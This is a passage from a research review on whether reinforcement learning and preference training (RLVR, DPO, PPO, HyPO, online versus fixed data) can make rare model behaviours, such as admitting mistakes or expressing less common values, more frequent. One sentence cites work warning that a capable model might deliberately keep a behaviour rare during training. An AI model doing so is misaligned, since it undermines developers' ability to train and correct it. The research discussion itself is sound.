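Clay and colleagues present their dense-reward results as evidence against this conclusion, but the results mostly fit it. A behaviour that appears in 3.92 percent of samples has a pass@128 of more than 99 percent. Even one that appears in 0.48 percent has a pass@256 of 71 percent, so Yue and colleagues would usually count it as something the starting model can do. The Manufactoria result is a better counterexample, because the starting model failed every puzzle at k = 128.

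Users usually see only one response, so an increase in pass@1 is a real improvement for them even if pass@256 falls. The fall matters more when a developer wants to train the model further, because if a good behaviour has dropped from 5 percent of responses to almost none, the next round of training has few examples of it to reward.

### Questions gained and lost

The best-known opposing evidence comes from ProRL, a recipe for much longer training runs. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the ProRL paper found that such training can expand what a model solves on tasks where the starting model performs poorly, particularly puzzles about shapes made of letters. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) later tested ProRL's models in *The Invisible Leash?*, but four of the team had also worked on ProRL, so the test wasn't independent.

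They counted a question as solved if at least one response passed the check, and compared each trained model with its starting model question by question. Most mathematics questions had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts each, questions in other tasks had between 1,024 and 16,384, and those in the tests of OLMo-2 1B had 256. The table also gives the questions gained as a share of those the starting model had failed, and the questions lost as a share of those it had solved.

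| Trained model | Gained | Lost | Share of failures gained | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 83 | 104 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, which Wu and colleagues call shrinkage of support. Two sets of samples from the same model would also differ by chance, but those gains and losses would tend to balance. However, the starting models had already solved most of the questions, so there were many more to lose than to gain. In five of the six rows, the trained model gained a larger share of the questions the starting model had failed than it lost of those the starting model had solved. Both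 shares are imperfect measures because many questions are too easy to lose and others too hard to gain.

The results also varied greatly between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier ProRL model solved 96 percent of questions in one attempt, compared with 12 percent for its starting model, and both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model solved 28 percent in one attempt, compared with 4 percent for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved only 30 percent, compared with 40 percent. On three other puzzles, it solved more than the starting model at every number of attempts shown.

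Very large values of k can exaggerate the losses. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model reached 93.3 percent with 8,192 attempts and the ProRL model reached 83.3 percent, a difference of three problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly produce the right one within 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues found that training concentrates a model's final answers on fewer values. The starting model may therefore have solved some of the lost problems through lucky guesses that the trained model no longer makes. However, hand checks by Yue and colleagues suggest that many rare successes involve sound reasoning.

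Other work in the same paper suggests that the number of questions a model can no longer solve grows during training. After 30 steps on a set of olympiad problems, a model trained with the DAPO recipe had gained 13 solvable questions and lost 22. After 300 steps it had gained 5 and lost 61 overall, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0 to 79.7 percent. Supervised fine-tuning, tested on another model, did not reduce the number of questions solved on any of six benchmarks.

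*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) interprets similar losses differently. During training, the model began to solve some problems that it had initially failed in 256 attempts, but the total fell because it stopped solving a larger number of others. Training only on problems with no successes in eight responses raised pass@256 above its starting level on two difficult benchmarks. Such problems are not necessarily extremely hard for the model, since one with a 5 percent success rate yields no success in eight responses 66 percent of the time.

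Theoretical work from 2026 tries to explain when losses occur. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), the starting model must eventually overtake the trained one if training reduces success on a sufficiently dense range of very hard problems, and otherwise need not. The paper presents the results of ProRL and of Yue and colleagues as two cases of this theorem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when the model's most common answer is correct and does harm when a correct answer exists but is less common. A rare desirable behaviour is by definition one of the less common answers. But the film line was also rare, and Qwen2-7B learned it almost perfectly starting from 3.52 percent, so the rule can't hold for every task.

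### Skills built from other skills

A model can also learn to produce a rare output without sampling it first, by getting better at the steps involved. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this by the way the success rates of the steps multiply. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem in about one attempt in a thousand. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90 percent, the model solves the whole problem about 35 percent of the time, even though no complete solution has yet earned a reward.

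Two controlled experiments produced conflicting results on how far reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model to predict the output of simple functions that transform strings of text. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one function to the result of another, in combinations it had not seen. The ability extended to chains of more than two functions and to a different task whose basic skills the model already had. Training on the same data by next-token prediction did not have these effects.

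*Select and Improve* (2026) used problems in finite-field arithmetic. When supervised fine-tuning included some two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the model's skill to problems with more parts. When fine-tuning included only the separate parts, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do each part. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings and suggests that some examples of combining skills may be essential in its setting.

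*Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69.4 percent of chains of three problems, compared with 40.3 percent after training on single problems. The gain is large, but the baseline was already well above zero, so the result provides little evidence about behaviours that start near zero.

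Admitting a wrong day count also takes several steps, since the model has to recheck an earlier figure, recognise the mistake and decide to mention it. If training on other tasks made each step more common, the whole behaviour could become common too. The experiments are encouraging for models that already combine such skills occasionally, but the evidence conflicts for models that never do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar consensus in the wider dispute, that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities a model already has and may unlock new ones near the edge of its competence.

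### From correct answers to good behaviour

Mathematics is a convenient test because a computer can check the answer, but the results may not carry over to behaviour such as admitting mistakes. A mathematics problem may be hard because the model doesn't know how to solve it. Most models can count the days between two dates, and Tsui's experiments suggest that they can often correct an error when it appears to be someone else's, but they rarely mention an error unprompted. If so, the obstacle is habit more than ability, and training might overcome it more easily. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. That would seriously limit progress in mathematics, but it would matter less for a model that already represents its mistakes internally and only needs to report them.

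Other differences make social behaviour harder to train than mathematics. Few conversations call for a correction, whereas every mathematics problem calls for a correct answer. A reward model may also score a good correction badly, while the correctness of a mathematical answer does not depend on who grades it. Even a pass@k of 100 percent would not show that a model does what users want every time, since it could reach that score while admitting its mistakes in only a few percent of replies.

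Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, warn that a sufficiently capable model might deliberately keep a behaviour too rare during training to be reinforced. Mathematics benchmarks would not normally reveal this possibility.

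## Experiments comparing fixed and freshly sampled preference data

Preference training rarely has an automatic check like those for mathematics, so a person or a model must judge each new response. Researchers have therefore tested whether a fixed set of labelled pairs works as well as fresh samples, and fresh samples usually work better. In most of these comparisons, however, the starting model already produced good responses fairly often, or nobody measured how often it did, so the results are only indirect evidence about rare behaviour.

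### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both sides of the comparison should use the same prompts, or a difference in topics could decide the result. Labels are harder to match because fresh responses need new ones, and if a better judge supplies them, fresh sampling may do better for that reason alone. Tang and colleagues avoided this by training a preference model on the fixed pairs to predict the better of two responses, then using it to label the fresh pairs. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) used a single reward model to label responses from every source.

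Fresh sampling usually still uses more compute, because the model must write responses and a judge must assess them throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that uses less compute, in which the developer samples one batch from the model before training and mixes it into an existing dataset. *OffSeeker* avoids online training because of its cost, and keeps only pairs in which the preferred attempt scored strictly higher, so a task on which every attempt failed equally badly would add nothing to its dataset.

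Finally, the models being compared should be equally far from the reference policy. A model that has moved further may score higher because it was optimised more strongly, or lower because it has begun to exploit errors in the labels. Tang and colleagues therefore compare models with the same KL divergence from the reference policy.

### The same judgements on different responses

Tang and colleagues used four public preference datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters to stand in for human labellers, and relabelled all the pairs with it. For offline training, they trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on these pairs using IPO, a close relative of DPO. For online training, they trained a second preference model, the same size as the policy, on the pairs. They then used it to label fresh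 samples from the policy and applied the same loss. They tried several training settings offline but only one online, which should have favoured offline training.

In both online and offline training, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets.

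One explanation is that fresh samples include good responses missing from the fixed data. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order would repeat the online run, so they shuffled them. The shuffled pairs had the same coverage but improved offline training very little, except perhaps on the chat dataset. Only heavy shuffling hurt performance. On most of these tasks, then, fresh sampling helped more by providing feedback on responses the model was likely to write at that point in training than by finding missing ones.

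That conclusion depends on the loss and model size. When the policy was trained only to imitate the better response in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, shuffled data closed much of the gap on two of the three tasks tested. Coverage may therefore matter more for the models developers deploy than for the small ones in the main experiment.

Better responses did not help much on their own. Tang and colleagues built pairs in which both responses came from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, but offline training on them barely improved the starting model. Pairing responses from early and late stages of the online run, which differed in quality, was not effective either. Datasets with at least one response from the starting model did better. For the payment schedule, this suggests pairing a good correction with the model's usual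 reply, since a comparison of two expert corrections provides no evidence against that reply.

Good responses were probably not rare in this experiment, because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model on all the responses in the datasets, both preferred and rejected, to give it wide coverage. They did not study the case where the offline data already contain the highest-reward responses, in which fresh samples may bring no clear gain.

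### Good responses that start out unlikely

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) varied how likely the best responses were at the start of training. In a toy problem, each response consisted of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its reward was the average of its tokens' rewards. The best tokens were unlikely under the reference policy in one version and likely in the other. Training on fresher samples helped in both, but stale samples did much more damage when the best tokens were unlikely.

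They then trained language models to write responses of a particular length. One task rewarded the shortest responses, which the starting model seldom wrote, and another rewarded responses close to the average length. A third also rewarded short responses, but used preference data in which 95 percent of the responses had been truncated. They trained the models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. To vary freshness, Tajwar and colleagues changed how many responses the model wrote in each batch, from 64 to 256, before a new batch replaced it. Each update always used 64 responses.

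Fresher samples led to faster learning and shorter responses on the first and third tasks, but made little difference on the second. DPO on fresh samples also beat ordinary DPO on both tasks with an unlikely target, while all methods performed similarly when the target was common. These results are direct evidence that fresh sampling matters more when the starting model rarely produces high-reward responses.

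But length is easier to learn than most rare behaviours because it comes in degrees. A response that is one sentence shorter already gets a higher reward, so a model can approach very short responses without sampling one at the start. A model has no similar gradual path from a plain payment schedule to one that admits the wrong day count. The experiment shows how quickly a model can move towards a distant target, but not whether it can find a behaviour that it never samples.

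In the third task, however, the fixed pairs contained many short responses that the starting model would rarely have written, and DPO moved the model towards them much more effectively than supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses did. A fixed dataset that includes unlikely responses can therefore teach a model to produce them, at least when they are unlikely because of their length. Tajwar and colleagues also found that the probability of the preferred responses rose in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on varied pairs from UltraFeedback, but fell in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on another dataset. They attribute the rise partly to greater differences between the two responses in each pair.

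### DPO against reinforcement learning

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO and PPO on safety, dialogue and programming. It also tests iterated DPO. In each round, the model writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and the model trained on the resulting pairs becomes the reference policy for the next round. The table shows the safety results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with helpfulness measured relative to an existing safety-trained model.

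| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Fine-tuning on safe responses, then DPO on the fixed pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterated DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, two rounds | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

The starting model already gave safe responses 41.6 percent of the time on average. If every prompt had that rate, almost half of all pairs sampled from the model would contain one safe and one unsafe response. A shortage of safe samples therefore cannot explain DPO's weak result on the fixed pairs. Xu and colleagues attribute it to noisy labels and to the mismatch between those pairs and the model's own responses. The safety rate reached 80.8 percent after they removed pairs of two unsafe responses, and 95.8 percent after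 they removed pairs of two safe ones, although the second step made the model less helpful.

In the experiments on APPS, a collection of programming problems, the starting model wrote five programs per problem, and test cases showed which were correct. For many problems, none were correct, so Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Iterated DPO still didn't help. On the hardest test problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 3.9 percent within five attempts before either kind of training, 3.7 percent after iterated DPO and 9.1 percent after PPO.

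DPO did even worse on CodeContests, a harder set of problems. Xu and colleagues used it to train a model on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the problems. The resulting model solved nothing, and many of its outputs were meaningless fragments. The starting model had solved 15.2 percent of the problems by submitting ten programs chosen from 1,000 for each problem, and PPO raised this to 22.4 percent. So adding missing correct responses to the training data does not guarantee that DPO will teach a model to produce them.

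The programming results don't show how rare a correct answer can be before PPO fails. The 3.9 percent success rate is an average over test problems, and the model could solve some training problems often and others never. PPO also needed careful tuning. An early version reduced success on introductory problems from 38.6 to 18.0 percent, while the final one raised it to 44.4 percent. Much of the improvement came from larger batches, which would also have contained more of the rare correct programs, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether that was why the larger batches helped.

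*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found smaller differences when both methods used the same preference data, with at most 60,908 pairs from each dataset. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO on reasoning, 2.9 higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Fresh samples therefore don't improve every desirable quality, possibly because the reward model scores some of them too low. The comparison did not measure how often the starting model showed any particular behaviour.

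### Fresh samples without new labels

Song and colleagues' coverage theorems show that DPO has weak control over responses outside its data. Their hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) addresses this weakness using fresh, unlabelled samples. Each training step has four parts.

1. Take a batch of fixed preference pairs and compute the ordinary DPO loss.
2. Have the current model write new responses to prompts from the dataset.
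3. For each new response, compute log(current probability / reference probability), which estimates how far the model has moved from the reference policy.
4. Update the model to reduce the DPO loss plus lambda times the KL penalty, where lambda sets the penalty's strength.

If the probability of an unlabelled response has drifted under DPO from one in a million to 9.5 percent, the model writes that response about once in ten samples, and each time the logarithm in the third part is about 11.5. The penalty therefore lowers the response's probability again, even if the response is an honest correction of the day count.

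Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summarization, using Pythia models of two sizes and three runs of each method. They measured win rate with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |

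HyPO produced better summaries than DPO while staying closer to the reference policy. Their scores from the learned reward model were similar at the larger model size, 2.51 for HyPO and 2.43 for DPO, and Song and colleagues note that PPO still has a higher win rate than HyPO. On a chat model with 8 billion parameters, HyPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0 to 30.7, while DPO raised it to 28.4. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, and HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

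Li and Khashabi later tested HyPO on two other 8-billion-parameter models and two datasets. It beat offline DPO by 2.3 to 3.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 in three of the four combinations and tied with it in the fourth. HyPO also beat DPO trained on labelled samples from the starting model in all four. Some of the benefit of fresh samples therefore comes from keeping the model close to its starting point.

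This does not help a developer find a missing behaviour. If none of the fixed pairs contains a correction and the model writes one among its fresh samples, nobody rewards it. The penalty would still allow the model to learn the behaviour. Raising the probability of a correction from 0.1 to 50 percent, while keeping the relative proportions of all other responses, adds only about 2.8 to the KL divergence, compared with 48.98 in the larger summarization run.

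### Own responses and borrowed ones

A dataset can also gain new behaviours from other models. Li and Khashabi trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, either on its own responses or on responses from a pool of other models, using the same prompts and the same reward model as judge. The model generated its own responses before training, so the experiment compared sources of responses and did not test the effect of refreshing them during training.

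Training on the model's own responses worked better for mathematics and coding, by 5.7 and 7.0 points, while training on responses borrowed from a pool of models worked better for creative writing and personal recommendations, by 2.9 and 3.3 points. An equal mixture did best overall, scoring 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3 for own responses and 27.9 for borrowed ones. Li and Khashabi suggest that the pool supplies more varied responses. That would fit the sampling hypothesis, but the benefit of borrowed responses could also come from better writing by the stronger models in the pool. Li and Khashabi did not measure which borrowed responses were rare under the starting model.

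*AIR* (2025) also found an advantage for responses borrowed from other models. For each instruction, the researchers collected four responses from the starting model and four from other models, then trained on four pairs. They kept the distribution of score differences the same for every method. Pairing one of the model's own responses with each of the four borrowed ones gave the best average result, 1.38 points above pairs of borrowed responses and 2.56 above pairs of the model's own. These mixed pairs compare the model's usual answer with one it might not have written, which a developer would want for the day count.

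Each pair still has to be labelled according to which response is better. *InCo-DPO* (2025) tested a rule that always labelled a stronger model's response as preferred and the trained model's own response as rejected, discarding pairs in which the stronger model's response had a lower reward. This did worse than using only the trained model's own responses. The paper suggests that the trained model's response was sometimes better, and that labelling it as rejected anyway distorted the preferences. The rule could also have taught the trained model to imitate the stronger model's style instead of its better content.

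The best source of responses may change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* tested two rounds of DPO in all four possible orders of the model's own and borrowed responses. For Llama-3, its own responses were better in every case. Across models, the paper describes an early stage, when borrowed responses teach preferences more effectively, and a later stage, when the model's own responses refine them. That order would be expected if a model first lacks good responses and then learns to produce them. But the stages describe preference training overall, and the experiment did not follow a particular behaviour as it went from rare to common.

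### Rarity as the untested variable

None of these comparisons varied how often the starting model showed an alignment behaviour, such as admitting an error, and then tested fixed against fresh data at each level. Tajwar and colleagues came closest, but they studied length rather than an alignment behaviour. A direct test could follow the method Clay and colleagues used for the film line, fine-tuning the model before preference training to make corrections more or less common. The fixed-data and fresh-data runs would need the same prompts, judge and number of labels.

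Tang and colleagues' online runs offer a realistic scale of 128,000 pairs (4,000 steps of 32 pairs each). If every prompt called for a correction and the starting model wrote all the responses, the expected number of pairs with exactly one correction would be as follows.

| Starting probability of a correction | Pairs with exactly one correction |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23,040 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 256 |
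| 1 in 10,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.26 |

The sampling hypothesis predicts the largest difference between fixed and freshly sampled data when the desired behaviour appears in perhaps one in 10,000 responses. At around that rate, a fixed dataset would stay at about 26 useful pairs, while fresh sampling could produce many more if training on a few early successes made the behaviour more common. The difference would be smaller at one in ten, where both kinds of training would have plenty of examples, and at one in a million, where both would probably have none.

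## A survey of people and 21 models

The comparisons of fixed and fresh data rarely recorded how often the starting model wrote the kind of response people wanted. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, did so for answers that express different values. They asked people which answers they preferred, counted how often models wrote the preferred answers by default, and tested whether training could make the rare ones more common.

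In one of their examples, a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would want a secular reply about healing taking time. If the model samples only secular replies, labellers who would prefer a religious one cannot show that preference.

### What people chose

The study uses two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (such as religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride) to secular-rational values (such as reason, individual choice and openness to social change). The second runs from survival values, which centre on economic and physical security and go with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, gender equality, environmental protection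 and a say in public decisions. The researchers considered four dimensions, and these two stood out in a pilot with about 200 people per country.

For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person judged 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast. Each prompt had four short answers, all written by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. One was the model's default answer, and the researchers chose the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. For 70 percent of the prompts, the dimension was one of the two above.

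A secular-rational answer scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0, and each person's score was the average across their answers. The other dimension was scored the same way, with self-expression at 1 and survival at 0. In all five countries, scores centred on the balanced position but spread widely in both directions. The countries differed little, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the everyday, non-political prompts.

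The scores leave out every case in which a person chose the default answer. That happened 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 percent in France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India. Random choice would have picked the default only 25 percent of the time, so it was popular in all five countries. Zhang and colleagues excluded these cases because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four options. When they included the default answers, the scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people still scored on the survival side and opinion on the traditional dimension remained balanced.

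The exclusion also leaves few choices per person, so some of the spread between people is due to chance. The average American saw 14 prompts on the two dimensions and rejected the default on five or six, or about three per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone who picked at random three times would have a 37 percent chance of scoring on the traditional side and the same chance of scoring on the secular-rational side.

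### What the models wrote

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 open and commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and sampled 20 answers to each. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer or the balanced one from the survey leaned further towards a given value. On answers the researchers had labelled by hand, its accuracy was 80 to 91 percent, depending on the language and dimension.

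In English, nearly all the models had average scores on the secular-rational and self-expression side. French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned the same way but less consistently, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked for an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B stressed inclusivity and civic engagement if the request was in English, and free access and saving time if it was in Hindi.

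In the study's headline result, the models' English answers matched only 41 percent of human preference scores. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at or above both. The figure therefore describes people's average leanings, not the share of answers they liked. It also depends heavily on the lowest-scoring models, since a single more traditional model could have raised it considerably.

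Comparing the spread of people with the spread of models has another weakness. Each model's score averages over about 21 prompts per dimension, while an American's may average over three choices, so people would look more varied than models even if preferences varied equally in both groups. But chance doesn't explain why the models all leaned the same way.

### Sets of four

For preference training, the most useful result is how often a labeller would have seen the scarcer kinds of answer at all. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers, about the most that labellers usually compare. Averaged over the models, 15 percent of sets contained at least one traditional answer and 30 percent contained at least one survival-oriented answer. (The paper's text says that 60 to 80 percent of sets lacked such answers, which doesn't quite fit the 85 and 70 percent that these averages imply.)

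If the probability of each behaviour were the same for every prompt, these rates would mean that about 4 percent of individual answers were traditional and 8.5 percent were survival-oriented. Both rates are far higher than one in a thousand, and a developer who collected thousands of sets would have some examples of each.

Raising the temperature, a sampling setting that determines how often a model picks less likely words, did not consistently produce a wider range of values. The settings tested ranged from zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word, to one, where it follows its own probabilities. More varied wording does not necessarily mean more varied values, since a model can word the same secular advice in many ways.

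Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They implement it with only a prompt, which instructs the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and to mark where each one begins. The model writes all four in one go, so each answer can depend on the ones before it. The prompt mentions neither of the two dimensions, yet the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent and the share with a survival-oriented one to 53 percent. Coverage of the more common values did not fall.

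GPT-4o's answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the difference. With ordinary sampling, all four began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off. In the varied set, one answer described procrastination as a possible need for rest or company, another offered to talk through the unfinished task, and a third suggested working on it for just five minutes.

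Negative correlation cannot account for all of this improvement. Suppose each answer has probability p of being traditional. A set of four independent answers includes a traditional one with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. If p stays the same, negative correlation can at most spread the traditional answers over as many sets as possible, which raises that probability to 4p, up to a maximum of 100 percent. The gain is largest when p is 25 percent, where the share of sets with a traditional answer rises from 68 to 100 percent, or by a factor of 1.46. Negative correlation alone could therefore have raised 15 percent to at most 22 percent, and 30 percent to at most 44 percent. The prompt must also have made each answer more likely to be traditional or survival-oriented.

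### Training on three versions of PRISM

To test whether the composition of these sets affects training, Zhang and colleagues used PRISM, a preference dataset focused on conversations about values. Kirk, Bartolo and colleagues (2024) built it from 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Zhang and colleagues kept the opening prompts, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and made three versions of the dataset, each with different answers.

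In one version of the experiment, Llama-3.3-70B wrote four independent answers to each prompt. The second version used PRISM's original answers, which the 21 models had written independently. In the third, Llama-3.3-70B wrote sets of varied answers using the prompt for diverse values. A GPT-4o judge then chose the answer in each set that most favoured a target value, such as tradition, so the experiment used no human preferences.

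They trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, either alone or followed by DPO or GRPO. They also tested prompt steering, which involves no training and shows the model ten chosen answers as examples. The same judge compared the resulting model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50 percent means no change. The table gives win rates after DPO, with the smaller model first.

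| Target value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, varied sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% / 49.8% | 56.3% / 52.9% | 81.2% / 81.6% |
| Survival | 50.9% / 58.1% | 61.6% / 60.0% | 80.8% / 85.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% / 51.0% | 52.7% / 51.9% | 70.1% / 64.0% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% / 59.0% | 63.2% / 61.5% | 95.8% / 87.1% |

Zhang and colleagues' summary says that results for all the fine-tuning methods were close to chance with independent answers and around 70 to 90 percent with varied sets. This is accurate for traditional and survival values, where varied sets gave 70 to 88 percent. For secular-rational values they gave only 55 to 70 percent, perhaps because the original models already tended towards those values and could shift less.

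One model prompted for variety beat 21 models sampled independently in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was using a prompt to steer the smaller model towards survival values, which left it below 50 percent with either dataset. Using 21 models helped a little with traditional and survival values, but much less than prompting one model for variety.

### Scarce examples or diluted ones

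The independently sampled datasets probably contained some traditional answers. If the 15 percent rate from the everyday prompts also held for PRISM, about 820 of the 5,463 training prompts would have had at least one. In the remaining sets, the judge had to choose among answers with similar values, and the researchers broke ties arbitrarily. DPO would then have received a few thousand useful comparisons mixed with many more whose labels were close to random. The experiment therefore suggests that a behaviour can be present in the data but too diluted to learn.

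GRPO is particularly relevant because it samples fresh answers during training. A judge compared each new answer with a randomly chosen answer from the dataset, and the reward depended on that comparison. Yet with the same KL penalty, the smaller model reached a win rate of only 51.2 percent for traditional values when the dataset contained independent answers, compared with 82.7 percent when it contained varied sets. Several of the other GRPO comparisons are less controlled, because Zhang and colleagues had to use stronger penalties with the independent answers to stop models from collapsing into refusals or one-word replies.

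Fresh sampling started from different points in these two runs. Supervised fine-tuning on the varied sets had raised the win rate for traditional values to 69.6 percent before GRPO began, while fine-tuning on independent answers had left it at 49.5 percent. After the varied sets, GRPO was improving on a behaviour that had already become more common, much as Clay and colleagues' models learned the film line once earlier training had made it more likely. The runs were also short. The smaller model wrote roughly 3,200 to 9,600 answers before its reward levelled off and training stopped, so the result doesn't show what much more sampling would have produced.

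### A default that hides an ability

Zhang and colleagues give a good defence of using one judge, GPT-4o, both to choose the answers and to evaluate the trained models, which can seem circular. They wanted to know whether a model could learn a given labeller's preferences from each dataset, and that question makes sense even if the labeller is sometimes wrong. On 120 comparisons labelled by hand, the judge was right 85.8 percent of the time for the traditional dimension and 78.3 percent for the survival dimension. Its choices also consistently favoured a single value, which human labellers' choices would not, so the failure with independent answers is more notable. The success with varied sets is harder to interpret, because a model might have learned phrases that GPT-4o associates with tradition, and the win rates don't measure whether its answers remained helpful.

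Zhang and colleagues also chose their two dimensions in advance. This barely weakens the negative result, since a model that cannot learn such broad differences from a dataset is unlikely to learn subtler ones from it. They acknowledge that the positive result is weaker, because they tested the benefits of varied sets only on these dimensions.

More importantly for the sampling hypothesis, the models could write answers that expressed traditional values when asked, but seldom did so by default. The study shows that preference data collected from default answers can miss an ability that a simple instruction would elicit. It does not test whether sampling could uncover a behaviour that a model cannot produce on request.

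Tsui's experiments suggest that correcting the day count may well be a hidden ability too. But a request for diverse values would probably produce four payment schedules with different advice about money, all based on the wrong number of days. A developer would have to ask for replies that differ in whether they check earlier answers. As with partial credit, the developer would already have to know what was missing.

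Traditional answers are also not something that nearly everyone wants. The human scores centred on the balanced position, so supporters and opponents of traditional answers might roughly cancel out in a pooled dataset. In the formula for net labels, a behaviour that wins half its comparisons gains nothing, however often it appears. Varied sets are most useful here for adapting models to different people or groups, as Zhang and colleagues intended. Better coverage could change a shared model where most users would welcome a correction, unless labellers' taste for familiar text counted against that correction.

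### How alike the models are

Other work, of which *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the best known, also finds that models tend to give similar answers, which would explain why sampling from 21 of them added so little. When asked for a metaphor about time, many models compared it to a river. Across 42 models, the paper reports an average similarity of 0.821 between answers to the same prompt and 0.781 between answers to the original prompt and answers to paraphrases of it. Rewording a prompt therefore does not produce a very different set of candidates.

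*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extended the comparison to 23 models and 13 languages. In every language, answers from a single model were more alike than answers from different people. Answers from different models were also more alike than people's, except in Basque, where people's answers were more alike.

The strength of this similarity is disputed. The original work concluded that 25 models' metaphors for time formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the exercise with 50 answers from each of 15 models and found more than two clusters in all 12 topics it examined. It also criticises the original work for comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts. Answers to the same prompt will almost always look alike by that standard, whoever writes them.

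Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make the more general criticism that any claim of excessive agreement between models depends on how much agreement one would expect if the models were independent. Among 72 models answering multiple-choice questions, much of the excess agreement disappeared once the analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others. But the paper also shows that this correction can hide real similarity, because when all the models in a sample share a mistake, the analysis treats the question as difficult. Comparing models with people avoids this statistical problem, but requires deciding which people to use and what kind of diversity matters.

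These objections apply more to the 41 percent figure than to the sets of four. Counting the sets that contain a traditional answer shows directly whether a labeller will see one, and that count doesn't depend on how varied people are or how much agreement between models would be normal.

### The Community Alignment dataset

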